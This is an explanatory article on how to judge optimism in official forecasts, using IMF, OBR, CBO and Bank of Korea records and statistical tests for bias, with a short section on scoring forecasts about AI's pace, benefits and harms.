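# Optimism in official forecasts, and how to judge what public bodies predict about AI

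## What an official forecast is and when to call it optimistic

An official forecast is a prediction published by a government, a public agency or an international body. In May 2010 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, agreed a loan to Greece and projected that the country's output in 2012 would be 5.5% below its 2009 level. Output fell by 17% and unemployment reached 25%, rather than the projected 15%, according to *Greece* (2013), an IMF staff evaluation of the loan.

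The evaluators thought critics could fairly call the growth projections too optimistic, though they blamed part of the shortfall on events outside the programme. Some of the IMF's Executive Directors, who represent its member countries, however, thought the optimism was evident only with hindsight, according to the IMF (2015) summary of their discussion. Settling that kind of disagreement requires a longer record than a single large miss, and some care in identifying what the forecaster was predicting.

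### Who makes official forecasts, and how

The IMF publishes its forecasts in the *World Economic Outlook* every April and October, with shorter updates in January and July. Many of the series run five years ahead, according to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The World Bank, which lends to developing countries, also makes forecasts. National finance ministries usually make the economic forecasts on which their budgets depend, and many countries also have a fiscal council, a public body independent of ministers that makes or checks budget forecasts. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), founded in 2010, makes the government's official forecast itself. A UK parliamentary committee heard in evidence that this is relatively unusual for a fiscal council. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes projections for Congress.

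*The WEO Forecasting Process*, from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, describes the IMF's iterative forecasting process. Senior staff first agree on a view of the world economy, with help from a global econometric model. The economist who covers each country then combines that view with local data, other forecasters' numbers and whatever the country's own officials have supplied. A central team checks that the country forecasts are consistent with each other. For example, all countries' current-account balances should add up to nearly zero, since one country's exports are another's imports. Staff then exchange revisions. The Executive Directors see the results twice before publication, and staff can change the numbers after the first meeting, but the board never formally endorses them. The process takes three to four months.

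The evaluators surveyed the country economists and found that they relied far more widely on spreadsheets, judgement and the national authorities' own forecasts than on econometric models. The World Bank's *Annex 1.1 Data and Forecast Conventions* describes a similar process, in which headquarters and country staff pass drafts back and forth, combining data, models and judgement.

All this contact with national officials leaves room for negotiation. Officials know their economies well, but they also have an interest in what the forecast is. At an IMF meeting in October 2013, India's finance minister asked what the Fund had learned since July that justified cutting its forecast of Indian growth from 5.6% to 3.8%. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Introduction, Motivation, and Main Findings* reproduces the exchange. The same office surveyed 179 officials from central banks and finance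 ministries. A large majority thought the forecasts were free of political influence, and fewer than half agreed that their country could influence the forecast for its own economy "in appropriate ways". The office added in a footnote that influence one country considers appropriate may look less benign to another.

In Britain the bargaining is mostly about policy. The OBR's three-member committee decides the forecast, but ministers see the numbers in time to act on them. According to the OBR's *Forecast methodology*, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, normally commissions a forecast at least ten weeks before a budget. About six weeks before the speech, the OBR sends a first estimate of the margin by which the government will meet or miss its fiscal targets if policy stays the same. Government departments estimate what each proposed measure would raise or cost, and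 the OBR questions those estimates until it can endorse them, though very occasionally the two sides still disagree at the end. The Treasury then adjusts its measures until they add up to the total it wants.

A small change in the growth forecast can therefore lead to a tax rise. In October 2026 the OBR judged that the government would meet its main fiscal rule, but by a small margin relative to the risks around the forecast (Hall-Strutt, 2026, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*, OBR website).

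Loans can depend on a forecast even more directly. The IMF may lend only if its projections show that the borrower can sustain its debts, and for very large loans its rules required a high probability of this. In 2010 IMF staff could not say that Greece met that standard. The board changed the rule so that a high risk of the crisis spreading abroad could justify the loan instead, but the central projection still had to show sustainable debt. It did, with growth returning in 2012 and public debt falling to 120% of gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's annual output) by 2020. When IMF evaluators updated the original projection with the weaker growth and inflation figures of early 2013 and revised data, debt in 2020 came out at about 180% of GDP. Only a debt restructuring in 2012, at the expense of private creditors, brought the projection back to about 120%.

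### Forecasts, baselines, scenarios and targets

Official documents mix four kinds of number about the future, and a reader who wants to keep score has to separate them.

A forecast in the strict sense is what the forecaster expects to happen. Once the outcome is in, anyone can mark it.

A baseline is what the forecaster expects on stated assumptions, usually that current policy continues. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz 2025) gives an example from American tax law. Taxpayers could deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes in 2025, but the limit drops to $10,000 after 2029. The CBO includes that drop in its projections because it is in the law, even if people expect Congress to change it. If Congress keeps the higher limit and the economy departs from the baseline as a result, the CBO's economists have not misjudged the economy. Similarly, the OBR told a committee of the UK Parliament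 that, unlike outside forecasters, it has to take the government's stated policy as given, especially on public spending.

An evaluator can judge a baseline forecast fairly only after checking whether its assumptions held, or after removing the effect of those that failed. The assumptions also need scrutiny, because they can be optimistic too. For example, a government can improve its baseline by announcing spending cuts for some distant year, because a forecaster who must follow stated policy has to count them.

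A scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, which need not be the most likely ones. After war broke out in the Middle East at the end of February 2026, IMF staff replaced the usual baseline in the April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) with a "reference forecast" of 3.1% world growth in 2026, which assumed that the disruption would fade by the middle of the year. They added an adverse scenario, with larger and longer-lasting rises in energy prices and growth of 2.5%, and a severe one, with growth of only about 2%. In the summary, they gave no probability for either scenario but noted that both became more likely the longer the fighting went on.

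Growth of 3% in 2026 would not prove the severe scenario wrong, since the IMF never predicted that the scenario would happen. An evaluator can still test the link it assumes between energy prices and growth. If energy prices followed the severe path and growth held up anyway, the IMF would have overestimated the damage that expensive energy does. By the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the staff had gone back to a baseline, which assumes, among other things, unchanged national policies and an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel in 2026.

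A target is a number that someone has committed to reaching. Greece's 2010 programme required it to cut its budget deficit to 7.6% of GDP in 2011, and the deficit was 9.6%. Missing a target is a failure of policy or bad luck, and is not in itself evidence about anyone's skill at forecasting. But when IMF economists forecast for a borrowing country, they generally assume that the government will carry out the agreed policies. The IMF evaluators concluded that their colleagues had overestimated Greece's ability to deliver the promised reforms.

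### Error, bias, horizon and vintage

Forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome. Greek output was forecast to fall by 5.5% between 2009 and 2012 and fell by 17%, so the error was −5.5 minus −17, or +11.5 percentage points. A positive error on growth means the forecast was too high. Some studies subtract the forecast from the outcome instead, which reverses the sign, so it helps to check which method each study uses before comparing their errors.

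Bias is a lean in the errors, on average, over a run of forecasts. Take an invented finance ministry that forecasts growth a year ahead:

| Year | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% | +1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3.0% | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0.5% | +1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0 |

The errors average +0.5 points, so the forecasts were too high on average. Suppose a neighbouring ministry had errors of +1, −1, +1 and −1. Its forecasts would be less accurate, with a typical miss of 1 point against 0.75, but unbiased, because the errors average zero. Four years are too few to rule out chance, which is why economists use statistical tests.

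Optimism is bias towards outcomes that are better, for the public or for the forecaster's sponsor, than those that occur. An optimistic error can be positive or negative, depending on the quantity being forecast. The error on Greek growth was positive, while the error on Greek unemployment was negative (a forecast of 15% minus an outcome of 25%, or −10 points). Both errors made the programme's expected results look better than the actual ones.

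Forecasters can also be too pessimistic, or be accused of it. The OBR had been "repeatedly disappointed" by British productivity, in the words of the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters*, and had lowered its forecasts several times. But by 2025, private-sector economists were warning against going too far the other way. City AM's *OBR risks being 'unreasonably pessimistic' as Reeves set to be given leeway* reports their view that it would be "unreasonably pessimistic" to assume productivity would stay almost stagnant forever. They cited AI as one reason for hope.

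A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast of British growth in 2026 from 1.9% to 1.4% (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*), and in March 2026 it lowered it again, to 1.1% (AJ Bell, *OBR lowers GDP outlook and sees CPI on target in 2026*). If growth turns out weak, the OBR will look much more accurate to an evaluator who scores only the last of these three forecasts than to one who scores only the first. The OBR deals with this by comparing several of its forecasts with the same outcome. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares the forecasts of July 2020, March 2023 and March 2024 with the outcome for the financial year 2024–25.

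A vintage is the edition of a forecast or statistic published on a given date. The IMF's forecast of world growth in 2026 was 3.3% in January, 3.1% in April and 3.0% in July (per Nukta's *Middle East war offsets AI gains as IMF sees slower global growth*). In October it was 3.1% again (per Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)), so "the IMF's forecast for 2026" is ambiguous without a month.

Outcome figures also have vintages, because statisticians revise them, and people forget this more easily. If statisticians later raise growth in the invented ministry's first year from 1.0% to 1.6%, its average error drops from +0.5 to +0.35 points, even though its forecasts haven't changed. Revisions of that size are ordinary. IPPR's *Navigating in the fog* reports that, before the pandemic, statisticians typically revised British productivity growth for a given year by about 0.6 points, up or down, within three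 years.

Greece's deficit overshot its 2011 target by two points, yet it had fallen by 6.0 points since 2009, exactly as planned. Both are true because statisticians had meanwhile raised the 2009 figure from 13.6% to 15.6% of GDP. Whether Greece did what it promised therefore depends on which 2009 figure is used. For a forecasting record, the first published figures are closer to what the forecaster was trying to predict, and the latest are closer to the truth. An evaluator can defend using either, provided they choose in advance and stick to that choice.

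### Pace, benefit and harm

Nearly everyone agrees which direction is better for growth and unemployment. Forecasts about AI are harder to label because they involve three separate quantities: how fast capabilities advance, how large the benefits are and how large the harms are. A forecaster can overestimate one and underestimate another. "Optimistic" and "gloomy" make sense only for forecasts of benefits and harms. Rapid progress is good or bad only through its effects, so a mistaken forecast of pace is either too fast or too slow, although people often call someone who expects rapid progress an AI optimist.

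Pace matters so much because it affects both of the others. In April 2026 the IMF said that faster adoption of AI could raise growth if it led to strong productivity gains. More capable systems can also do more damage, for example when criminals use them, and faster progress makes those systems arrive sooner.

Suppose a government agency forecasts the share of office tasks that AI will be able to do unaided in five years. It assumes that every 10% of office tasks AI can do adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth and makes 50 serious cyberattacks possible each year. Both assumptions are right, but AI advances twice as fast as the agency expected. All the figures are invented.

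| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks AI can do unaided | 10% | 20% | −10 points | Too slow |
| Addition to annual growth | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | −0.2 points | Too gloomy |
| Serious cyberattacks a year | 50 | 100 | −50 | Too comfortable |

Because the agency underestimated the pace, it was too pessimistic about growth and too optimistic about danger. The finance ministry collects more tax than it expected, but hospitals that bought protection against 50 attacks a year face more than that. The forecasts of pace, growth and attacks were all too low, so all three errors are negative, and the sign alone doesn't show which forecasts were optimistic.

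Errors can also cancel. Suppose the example is the same except that each tenth of office tasks adds only 0.1 points to growth, half of what the agency assumed. The addition to growth is then 0.2 points, exactly as forecast, and the agency appears to have judged AI well even though it missed half of the progress and half of the attacks. An accurate growth forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understood the technology, and no evidence that the accompanying forecast of harm is sound.

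The example simplifies by assuming that benefit and harm rise in step with capability. Companies may need years to reorganise their work around a new tool, while an attacker can start using it the week it comes out. Defenders get the tool too, though, and may use it well. If the benefits do lag, an agency that underestimated how fast capability would grow would see its forecasts of harm proved wrong first, while its growth forecasts still looked accurate.

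## How to test a forecasting record for bias

Most of the work in testing a forecasting record is deciding which forecasts to compare with which outcomes, before calculating any statistics. Evaluators who decide this after seeing the errors can often get the answer they hoped for, so it is best to write the choices down before looking at the errors.

### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first decides exactly which quantity to test. In January 2025 the CBO projected the US budget deficit for the financial year ending that September. It later calculated that the projected deficit was $101 billion too large if revenue includes customs duties and $13 billion too small if it doesn't (CBO 2026). The government raised tariffs after the projection, and the CBO has to assume that current law continues, so the figure without customs duties is the fairer test of its forecasting.

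Forecasts at different horizons, such as one year and five years ahead, can have quite different records, and pooling them hides the difference. CBO (2023), a review of the agency's economic forecasts since 1976, separately scores forecasts of average growth over two years and over five years.

The evaluator then collects the forecasts as first published, since later editions may include information that nobody had at the time. This can be tedious when there is no ready-made dataset. For *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, Seong and Lee (2025) copied the numbers by hand from press releases and reports going back to 1999. To compare forecasters, the evaluator needs forecasts from each that cover the same years. The CBO has its own two-year growth forecasts going back to 1976, but it starts the comparison in 1980, when data from its private-sector benchmark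 begin.

The evaluator also needs to choose which vintage of the outcome data to use. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, still the usual starting point for this kind of testing, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) compared American business forecasts with the first annual estimates. The evaluator then subtracts each outcome from its forecast to get a list of errors to test.

### Testing the errors

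Suppose a finance ministry has made ten forecasts of growth a year ahead, with errors of +0.4, −0.5, +0.8, −0.2, +0.6, +4.5, −0.6, +0.3, +1.2 and −0.5 percentage points. A crisis struck in the sixth year. We assume for now that the errors are independent, meaning that one error gives no information about the next.

The simplest test is whether the mean error differs from zero by more than chance would explain:

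mean error = sum of errors ÷ n

standard error = s ÷ √n

t = mean error ÷ standard error

Here n is the number of forecasts and s is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they scatter. The ministry's mean error is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 1.5, so the standard error is 1.5 ÷ √10, or 0.47, and t is about 1.3. With ten forecasts, t must be above 2.26 or below −2.26 to be significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that an unbiased forecaster would get a result that extreme only one time in twenty. The ministry's record therefore shows no statistically significant bias. However, the 95% confidence interval for its true bias runs from about −0.5 to +1.7 points, which is consistent with anything from mild pessimism to serious optimism.

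A sign test uses only the direction of each error. If the median error is zero, positive and negative errors are equally likely. The ministry has six positive errors out of ten, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 75% of the time. Nine of the ten errors would have to have the same sign for a significant result. Ignoring the size of the errors loses information, but it also prevents one very large error from dominating the result.

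Both tests can miss a forecaster who exaggerates in each direction. Mincer and Zarnowitz dealt with this by fitting a line through the outcomes and forecasts:

outcome = a + b × forecast + residual

The evaluator fits the line outcome = a + b × forecast and tests together whether a is 0 and b is 1. Both should hold if the forecasts are unbiased and efficient, where "efficient" means that the errors are unrelated to the level of the forecast. When b is 1, outcomes are one point higher on average when forecasts are one point higher. Suppose a body's growth forecasts average 2% and the fitted line is outcome = 1 + 0.5 × forecast. Growth then averages 3% when the forecast is 4%, and 1% when the forecast is zero. The mean error is zero, but anyone who knew the record could improve the forecasts by moving each one halfway towards 2%.

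A failed joint test therefore doesn't establish that the forecasts lean in one direction on average. Mincer and Zarnowitz recommended following it with separate tests of the mean error and the slope. They also split the mean squared error into a part due to bias, a part due to a wrong slope and an unexplained remainder. The invented ministry's mean squared error is 2.38, of which bias contributes 0.6 squared, or 0.36, which is 15% of the total. Removing the average error would cut the ministry's root mean square error (the square root of the mean squared error, a common measure of the typical miss) only from 1.54 to 1.42 points, so even a bias that matters for the public finances can be a small part of what makes forecasts inaccurate.

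A more general test is whether anyone could have predicted the errors from information available at the time:

error = c + d × information known when the forecast was made + residual

If the forecaster used that information well, c and d are both zero. The information might be last year's error, the oil price or another body's forecast. Economists call this an orthogonality test. It is easy to include information the forecaster didn't have by mistake, because much of what now looks like background knowledge only became available later. Seong and Lee pointed out, for example, that Korea's statistical office dates recessions only afterwards, so the Bank of Korea could not have known the official dates when it made its forecasts.

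Finally, the evaluator compares the record with a benchmark. The benchmark might be a naive forecast, such as the average growth of recent years, or other forecasters' predictions for the same period. According to CBO, when it greatly overestimated something, the White House and private forecasters typically did too. An error that everyone made is more likely to come from a surprise than from one institution's incentives, although the forecasters may all have shared a mistaken belief.

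A benchmark also makes differences easier to detect. If two forecasters face the same shocks, subtracting one's error from the other's in each year removes most of the noise. For example, if each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the correlation between them is 0.9, the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.67 points. This comparison can show that a ministry is more optimistic than its rivals, but it can't measure any optimism they share.

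To compare accuracy instead of bias, the evaluator does the same with squared or absolute errors. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2022) did this in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, using growth forecasts from the IMF and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They found little difference in accuracy between the two organisations' forecasts for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016.

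### How many forecasts are enough

The invented ministry passed its test, but it might well have passed with a real bias. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a bias that exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent forecasts needed is roughly

n = (2.8 × s ÷ true bias)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% level, and 0.84, from the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a true bias of 0.5, n is 71. A ministry that publishes one forecast a year would need seven decades to reach that number, and by then its models and staff would have changed. With ten forecasts, the chance of detecting the same bias is less than one in five, so a finding of "no significant bias" in a short record is very weak evidence of no bias. The paired comparison described above needs only about 15 years to detect a half-point difference between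 two forecasters.

The obvious way to get more forecasts is to add countries, but a global recession produces the same kind of error in many of them at once. If n errors all have the same correlation r with each other, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent errors. Thirty countries whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth about three. Adding more countries hardly helps, since even a thousand would be worth fewer than three and a half. Adding years does help. If shocks in different years are unrelated, 23 years of forecasts for the thirty countries, or 690 forecasts in all, contain about as much information as the 71 independent forecasts that the ministry needed.

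An evaluator who treats those 690 forecasts as independent will report a standard error about a third of the correct size, and may well find a "highly significant" bias that comes from only one or two bad years. The simplest remedy is to average the errors across countries within each year and test the yearly averages. Akgun and colleagues developed more elaborate methods for the same problem after finding that differences between the two forecasters' errors moved strongly together across countries.

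### What can distort the result

One crisis can dominate a record. The table shows the invented ministry's results with and without its sixth year.

| | All ten years | Without the crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | +0.60 | +0.17 |
| Median error | +0.35 | +0.30 |
| Standard deviation | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| Standard error | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| t | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The crisis accounts for three-quarters of the total error. It also more than doubles the standard deviation, which makes any bias in the ordinary years harder to detect. It still belongs in the record, though the ministry especially may be tempted to drop it. Growth forecasts are supposed to average over crises, and leaving them out makes forecasters who ignore the risk look better than they are.

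Whether the ministry made a mistake depends partly on whether its forecast was meant as a mean, a median or a most likely value. If an economy grows 2.5% in nine years out of ten and shrinks 2% in the other, with no warning, its average growth is 2.05%. A forecaster who publishes the most likely outcome every year will say 2.5% and be exactly right nine times out of ten, but will have a mean error of +0.45 percentage points. The mean-error test would class this forecaster as optimistic, even though the forecasts were honest. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) sets out a separate test for each of the three measures. Official bodies don't always make clear which one they are reporting, so it is worth reporting results with and without the crisis. Anyone planning a budget over many years, though, needs the mean, because it takes account of the money lost in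 bad years.

A less visible problem is that when forecast horizons overlap, one surprise can affect several errors. A forecast made in autumn 2018 for growth in 2020 and one made in autumn 2019 for growth in 2021 both came before the pandemic, so it affected both errors. The overlap is worse for multi-year averages. The CBO made 40 five-year growth forecasts between 1979 and 2018, but they contain only eight separate five-year spans. Economists usually use Newey-West standard errors, which allow for correlation between neighbouring errors. These work well in long records but tend to be too small in short ones.

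Data revisions can make forecasts look biased or hide a bias. Seong and Lee compared the Bank of Korea's growth forecasts mostly with final estimates, and found that the Bank underestimated growth by an average of 0.43 points in half-years that had already ended when it published. Later upward revisions to the growth data are a more likely explanation than pessimism at the Bank. Against the same final figures, the Bank's forecasts made three quarters ahead were significantly too high, by 0.50 points, although Seong and Lee say in their introduction that they found no bias in growth forecasts similar to the one in inflation forecasts. If growth in those years was also revised upwards, the forecasts would have looked even more optimistic against the first published figures.

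The choice of period matters just as much. The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts were mostly too high in 2013–16 and 2019–20 and too low in 2021–22, so a critic could make a case for either bias by choosing where to start and stop. A sensible evaluator uses the whole record, or splits it only where there is a reason to, such as a change in who makes the forecast.

### The Bank of Korea and its inflation target

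The Bank of Korea forecasts inflation and also sets interest rates to bring it to a target, which has been 2% since 2016. Seong and Lee suspected that the forecasts were biased towards the target. They tested the Bank's half-yearly inflation forecasts from 1999 to 2024, at horizons from the current quarter to four quarters ahead, with 25 to 45 forecasts at each horizon.

The mean errors ran from −0.13 to +0.30 points, and none was significant at the 5% level. The Mincer-Zarnowitz test showed a problem only at four quarters. The slope there was 0.42, so when the Bank forecast inflation one point higher, actual inflation was on average only 0.42 points higher.

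Then Seong and Lee split the record according to whether inflation was above or below the target when the Bank made its forecast:

error = p × (1 if inflation was at or below target, otherwise 0) + q × (1 if inflation was above target, otherwise 0) + residual

The coefficients p and q are the mean errors in the two situations. In its forecasts one quarter and three quarters ahead, the Bank predicted too much inflation when inflation was below target and too little when it was above. In both cases it expected inflation to be closer to the target than it turned out to be. Since the target is the outcome the Bank wants, both errors count as optimistic, even though they have opposite signs. The ordinary mean-error test showed almost no bias because it added the errors together, and they nearly cancelled.

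This is a good reason to split a record when there are prior grounds to expect the error to change direction. It is less clear how much the result proves about the Bank. The result for three quarters ahead rests on 15 forecasts made when inflation was below target and 10 made when it was above, and the errors tended to keep the same sign for years. Four quarters ahead, where a pull towards the target ought to be at least as strong, the split mean-error test found no significant bias. A central bank that expects its interest-rate decisions to work also has an honest reason to forecast a return to target. However, Seong and Lee cite research that found the same pattern in the European Central Bank's forecasts, which makes it less likely that the result is due to chance.

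They also tried to predict the Bank's errors in advance, using only information available at the time. Because errors persisted, they assumed that each would be some fraction of the one before. Adjusting the forecasts for these predicted errors reduced the root mean square error of the one-quarter forecasts by 26% in 2016–19, but increased it by 4% from 2020 to early 2024. Three quarters ahead, the adjustment made the forecasts worse by more than a fifth in both periods, even though the split test had found bias at that horizon. So a statistically significant bias in past forecasts can be too unstable to predict the next error.

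### When bias is rational

All these tests treat errors of +1 and −1 as equally bad. For many forecasters, however, errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, which is called asymmetric loss. Suppose a finance ministry has to make emergency cuts when growth falls short of its forecast, but only ends up with spare money when growth exceeds it, so it judges a forecast that is one point too high to be three times as bad as one that is one point too low.

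Raising the forecast slightly increases the cost if growth comes in below it and reduces the cost if growth comes in above it. The ministry minimises its expected cost when

chance of growth below forecast = cost of a point too low ÷ (cost of a point too high + cost of a point too low)

which is 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 25%. If the ministry expects growth of 2%, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it should publish a forecast of about 1.0%. Its mean error will be −1.0, and with enough years it will fail the test for bias. It has nevertheless used its information perfectly. Reverse the costs, so that a gloomy forecast frightens investors or embarrasses the minister, and the same calculation gives a forecast of 3.0%.

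The size of the shift depends on the uncertainty as well as on the consequences of error. At a longer horizon, where the standard deviation might be 3 points, the optimistic ministry would add 2 points instead of 1. So a bias that grows with the horizon could come from rational shading or from overconfidence about the distant future.

*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) examined 108 professional forecasters of US output growth in current prices, each with at least 20 quarterly forecasts. Ninety of them forecast too low on average. When overestimates and underestimates of the same size were assumed to be equally bad, close to 30% of the forecasters failed a test of rationality at the 5% level. When the test allowed forecasters to treat one kind of error as worse than the other, the failure rate dropped to about 5%, which is what chance alone would produce.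 Typically, they only had to treat an overestimate as about one and a half times as bad as an equal underestimate.

Their method assumes that a single cost ratio can explain a constant bias but not one that changes with circumstances. The ministry that fears shortfalls should overestimate growth about one year in four, whatever the circumstances. If it overestimates growth in 10% of cases after a good year and 40% after a bad one, no single cost ratio fits, and the ministry is ignoring useful information in last year's figures. The Bank of Korea's pattern wouldn't fit a single ratio either, because its errors changed direction with the state of inflation. That pattern would fit a bank that was reluctant to forecast missing its own target.

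Elliott and colleagues acknowledged that, with only a few dozen forecasts per person, their test had little power to catch people who used information badly, so passing it doesn't establish that a forecaster was rational. Standard tests can also miss problems, because a forecaster whose mistakes push the numbers up and whose caution pushes them down can look unbiased. An earlier paper, *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2002), applied a similar method to IMF and OECD forecasts of budget deficits in seven large economies. Rejections of rationality fell from 36 to 7 once the test allowed forecasters to treat overprediction and underprediction as unequally bad, but each series had only about 20 observations, so this test had the same limitation.

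If the only evidence is a steady bias, an evaluator can always make it look rational by assuming that errors in one direction hurt the forecaster more than errors in the other. Testing that explanation requires outside evidence about what the forecaster stands to lose. Elliott and colleagues made a start by comparing occupations in a smaller survey. They expected academics to have less reason to shade their forecasts than industry economists, but were less sure what to expect from banks. At the 10% level, none of the six academics failed the test of rationality with equal losses, compared with one of twelve industry forecasters and six of fifteen from banks. These samples are too small to settle the question, but Elliott and colleagues took the results as a hint that unequal losses help to explain biased forecasts.

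So a significant bias doesn't by itself prove that a public body is incompetent or dishonest, but it does make the forecast unsafe to use as published. A local council that sets its budget using the optimistic ministry's 3.0% will overspend on average, even if it was rational for the ministry to publish that figure.

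## What the record shows for the IMF and the World Bank

In ordinary times, the IMF's growth forecasts for the current year and the next have been about right on average. Its forecasts for two to five years ahead have usually been too high. The World Bank's record is shorter and covers mainly developing countries, where its forecasts have been too high even for the current year. The IMF, like private forecasters, rarely predicts recessions, so the size of the measured bias depends heavily on whether the evaluator includes recession years.

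### This year and next

Celasun, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts*, compared the IMF's growth forecasts for 2004–17 with the outcomes in almost all of its member countries. They covered the April and October forecasts, from the current year to five years ahead, and measured outcomes with the figures that the IMF published in the autumn of the following year, before later revisions. They left out years in which a country suffered a war or a major natural disaster, and all of 2009, when the financial crisis hit growth almost everywhere, so their results describe fairly normal times. They subtract the forecast from the outcome, so forecasts that were too high appear as negative errors in their charts.

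In the median country, forecasts for the current year were on average about 0.1 percentage points too low, and forecasts for the next year had an average error close to zero. The main exception was low-income countries, where next-year forecasts were typically about 0.35 points too high.

Individual forecasts still missed by a lot. In the typical advanced economy, the root mean square error was 0.7 points for an October forecast of the current year and 1.8 points for an April forecast of the next year. In emerging and low-income countries, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 points for the October forecast and just over 2 points for the April one. Errors were hardly larger at longer horizons, which suggests that forecasters learn most of what they know about a particular year's growth in the eighteen months before that year ends.

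Private forecasters are about as accurate as the IMF. Celasun and colleagues compared the IMF's forecasts with Consensus Economics' surveys of private forecasters. Against the March and September surveys, taken just before the IMF usually publishes, the IMF was more accurate in 56–66% of countries at three of the four short horizons. At the fourth, the April forecast for the next year, it was more accurate in only about 40%. The private forecasters were more accurate in most countries when the comparison used the April and October surveys, which had a few more weeks of data.

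*IMF Forecasts* (2014), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found the same sensitivity to timing. It also found that the IMF's errors for the G20, a group of large economies, closely matched those of private forecasters in size and pattern, and argued that this counts against an organisational bias. The match is good evidence against a bias peculiar to the IMF, but the IMF and private forecasters could still share the same optimism.

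### The weight of recessions

The evaluators also calculated the IMF's errors separately for recessions. The table gives the median errors, in percentage points, for April forecasts of the next year's growth between 1991 and 2011. Positive numbers mean the forecast was too high.

| Countries | All years | Recession years | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.29 | +6.27 | 0.00 |
| Advanced | +0.30 | +4.14 | 0.00 |
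| Emerging and developing | +0.04 | +6.50 | −0.30 |
| Low-income | +0.50 | +7.03 | +0.11 |
| With an IMF programme | +0.43 | +7.03 | +0.07 |

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office concluded that the optimism in IMF forecasts was not systemic, because it came mostly from failing to predict recessions that other forecasters also missed. Forecasts were mostly too high in the 1990s and too low for several years in the mid-2000s, so studies of different periods have reached opposite conclusions.

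Nobody knows in advance which years will bring a recession, so an evaluator who removes recession years is selecting years by their outcome. Forecasts that allow for the chance of a recession should be slightly too low in years without one, so errors that centre on zero in those years suggest that the forecasters made no such allowance. In the table, only the forecasts for emerging and developing countries are slightly too low in ordinary years, as that allowance would make them.

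The same reasoning applies to the finding that short-term forecasts in 2004–17 had little bias, because that finding excludes 2009 and the worst disasters. Severe slumps also recur. Celasun and colleagues cite an IMF count of 58 episodes since the mid-1990s in which a country's output per person fell by a fifth or more.

Forecasters are often slow to recognise a recession even after it has started. *Growth—Now and Forever?* (Ho and Mauro, 2016) cites earlier research on a large sample of countries, which found that forecasts still missed two-thirds of recessions by April of the year they occurred. An IMF growth forecast for next year is therefore best read as a forecast of growth assuming no recession.

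### Two to five years ahead

At longer horizons, forecasts were too optimistic even with the worst years excluded. Celasun and colleagues found that, in the median country, forecasts were about 0.3 points too high two years ahead and about 0.5 points too high three to five years ahead. In a quarter of countries, the bias at three to five years was more than one point. This upward bias was statistically significant in more than a quarter of countries, and forecasts were significantly too low in about 6%. Forecasts for emerging Europe were the most consistently optimistic, while those for developing Asia were often too pessimistic.

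Small errors in annual growth forecasts add up. If a growth forecast is right about the first year, 0.3 percentage points too high in the second and 0.5 points too high in each of the next three, it overstates output after five years by about 1.8%. A finance ministry that relied on it would overestimate its tax revenue.

For close to half of countries, the IMF's growth forecasts three to five years ahead were also less accurate than a naive forecast, which was the country's average past growth as known at the time. For half of the advanced economies, the naive forecast was at least as accurate as even the IMF's April forecast for the next year.

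The IMF Independent Evaluation Office had earlier reported that the medium-term forecasts were clearly more accurate than naive ones. The two findings are compatible because the office's naive forecast assumed no change in growth, while Celasun and colleagues used a long average. Growth tends to return towards its average after an unusual year, so the average is harder to beat.

The office also described the medium-term forecasts as unbiased for most countries. It had found that they were too high on average in two-thirds to three-quarters of 180 countries over 1990–2011, but that the bias was statistically significant in only 20–30% of them. This is weak evidence that the rest were unbiased, because the office had only about two decades of forecasts. With errors of the usual size, it would take about a century of forecasts to reliably detect a half-point bias in one country.

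Forecast errors move together across countries, so pooling the countries adds less evidence than it would if the errors were independent. In nearly 40% of countries, the errors in five-year forecasts rose and fell with the errors in forecasts for China. The results for 2004–17 may therefore mostly reflect one event, the long weakness after the financial crisis. Celasun and colleagues think this weakness probably explains why medium-term optimism grew in many advanced economies. But it can't explain all the optimism, because forecasts for emerging and low-income countries were even more optimistic in 1990–2003 than in 2004–17, typically by 0.4 to 1.0 points.

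The forecasts are also more optimistic when an economy is weak. In about a third of advanced economies, the IMF tended to forecast too much growth when it judged that the economy had spare capacity, possibly because forecasters assumed the economy would use up the slack within a few years. Ho and Mauro similarly found that, across 188 countries, forecasts made after a year of below-trend output were more optimistic than others. Medium-term forecasts that show a strong recovery from a slump therefore deserve particular suspicion.

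### Ten and twenty years ahead

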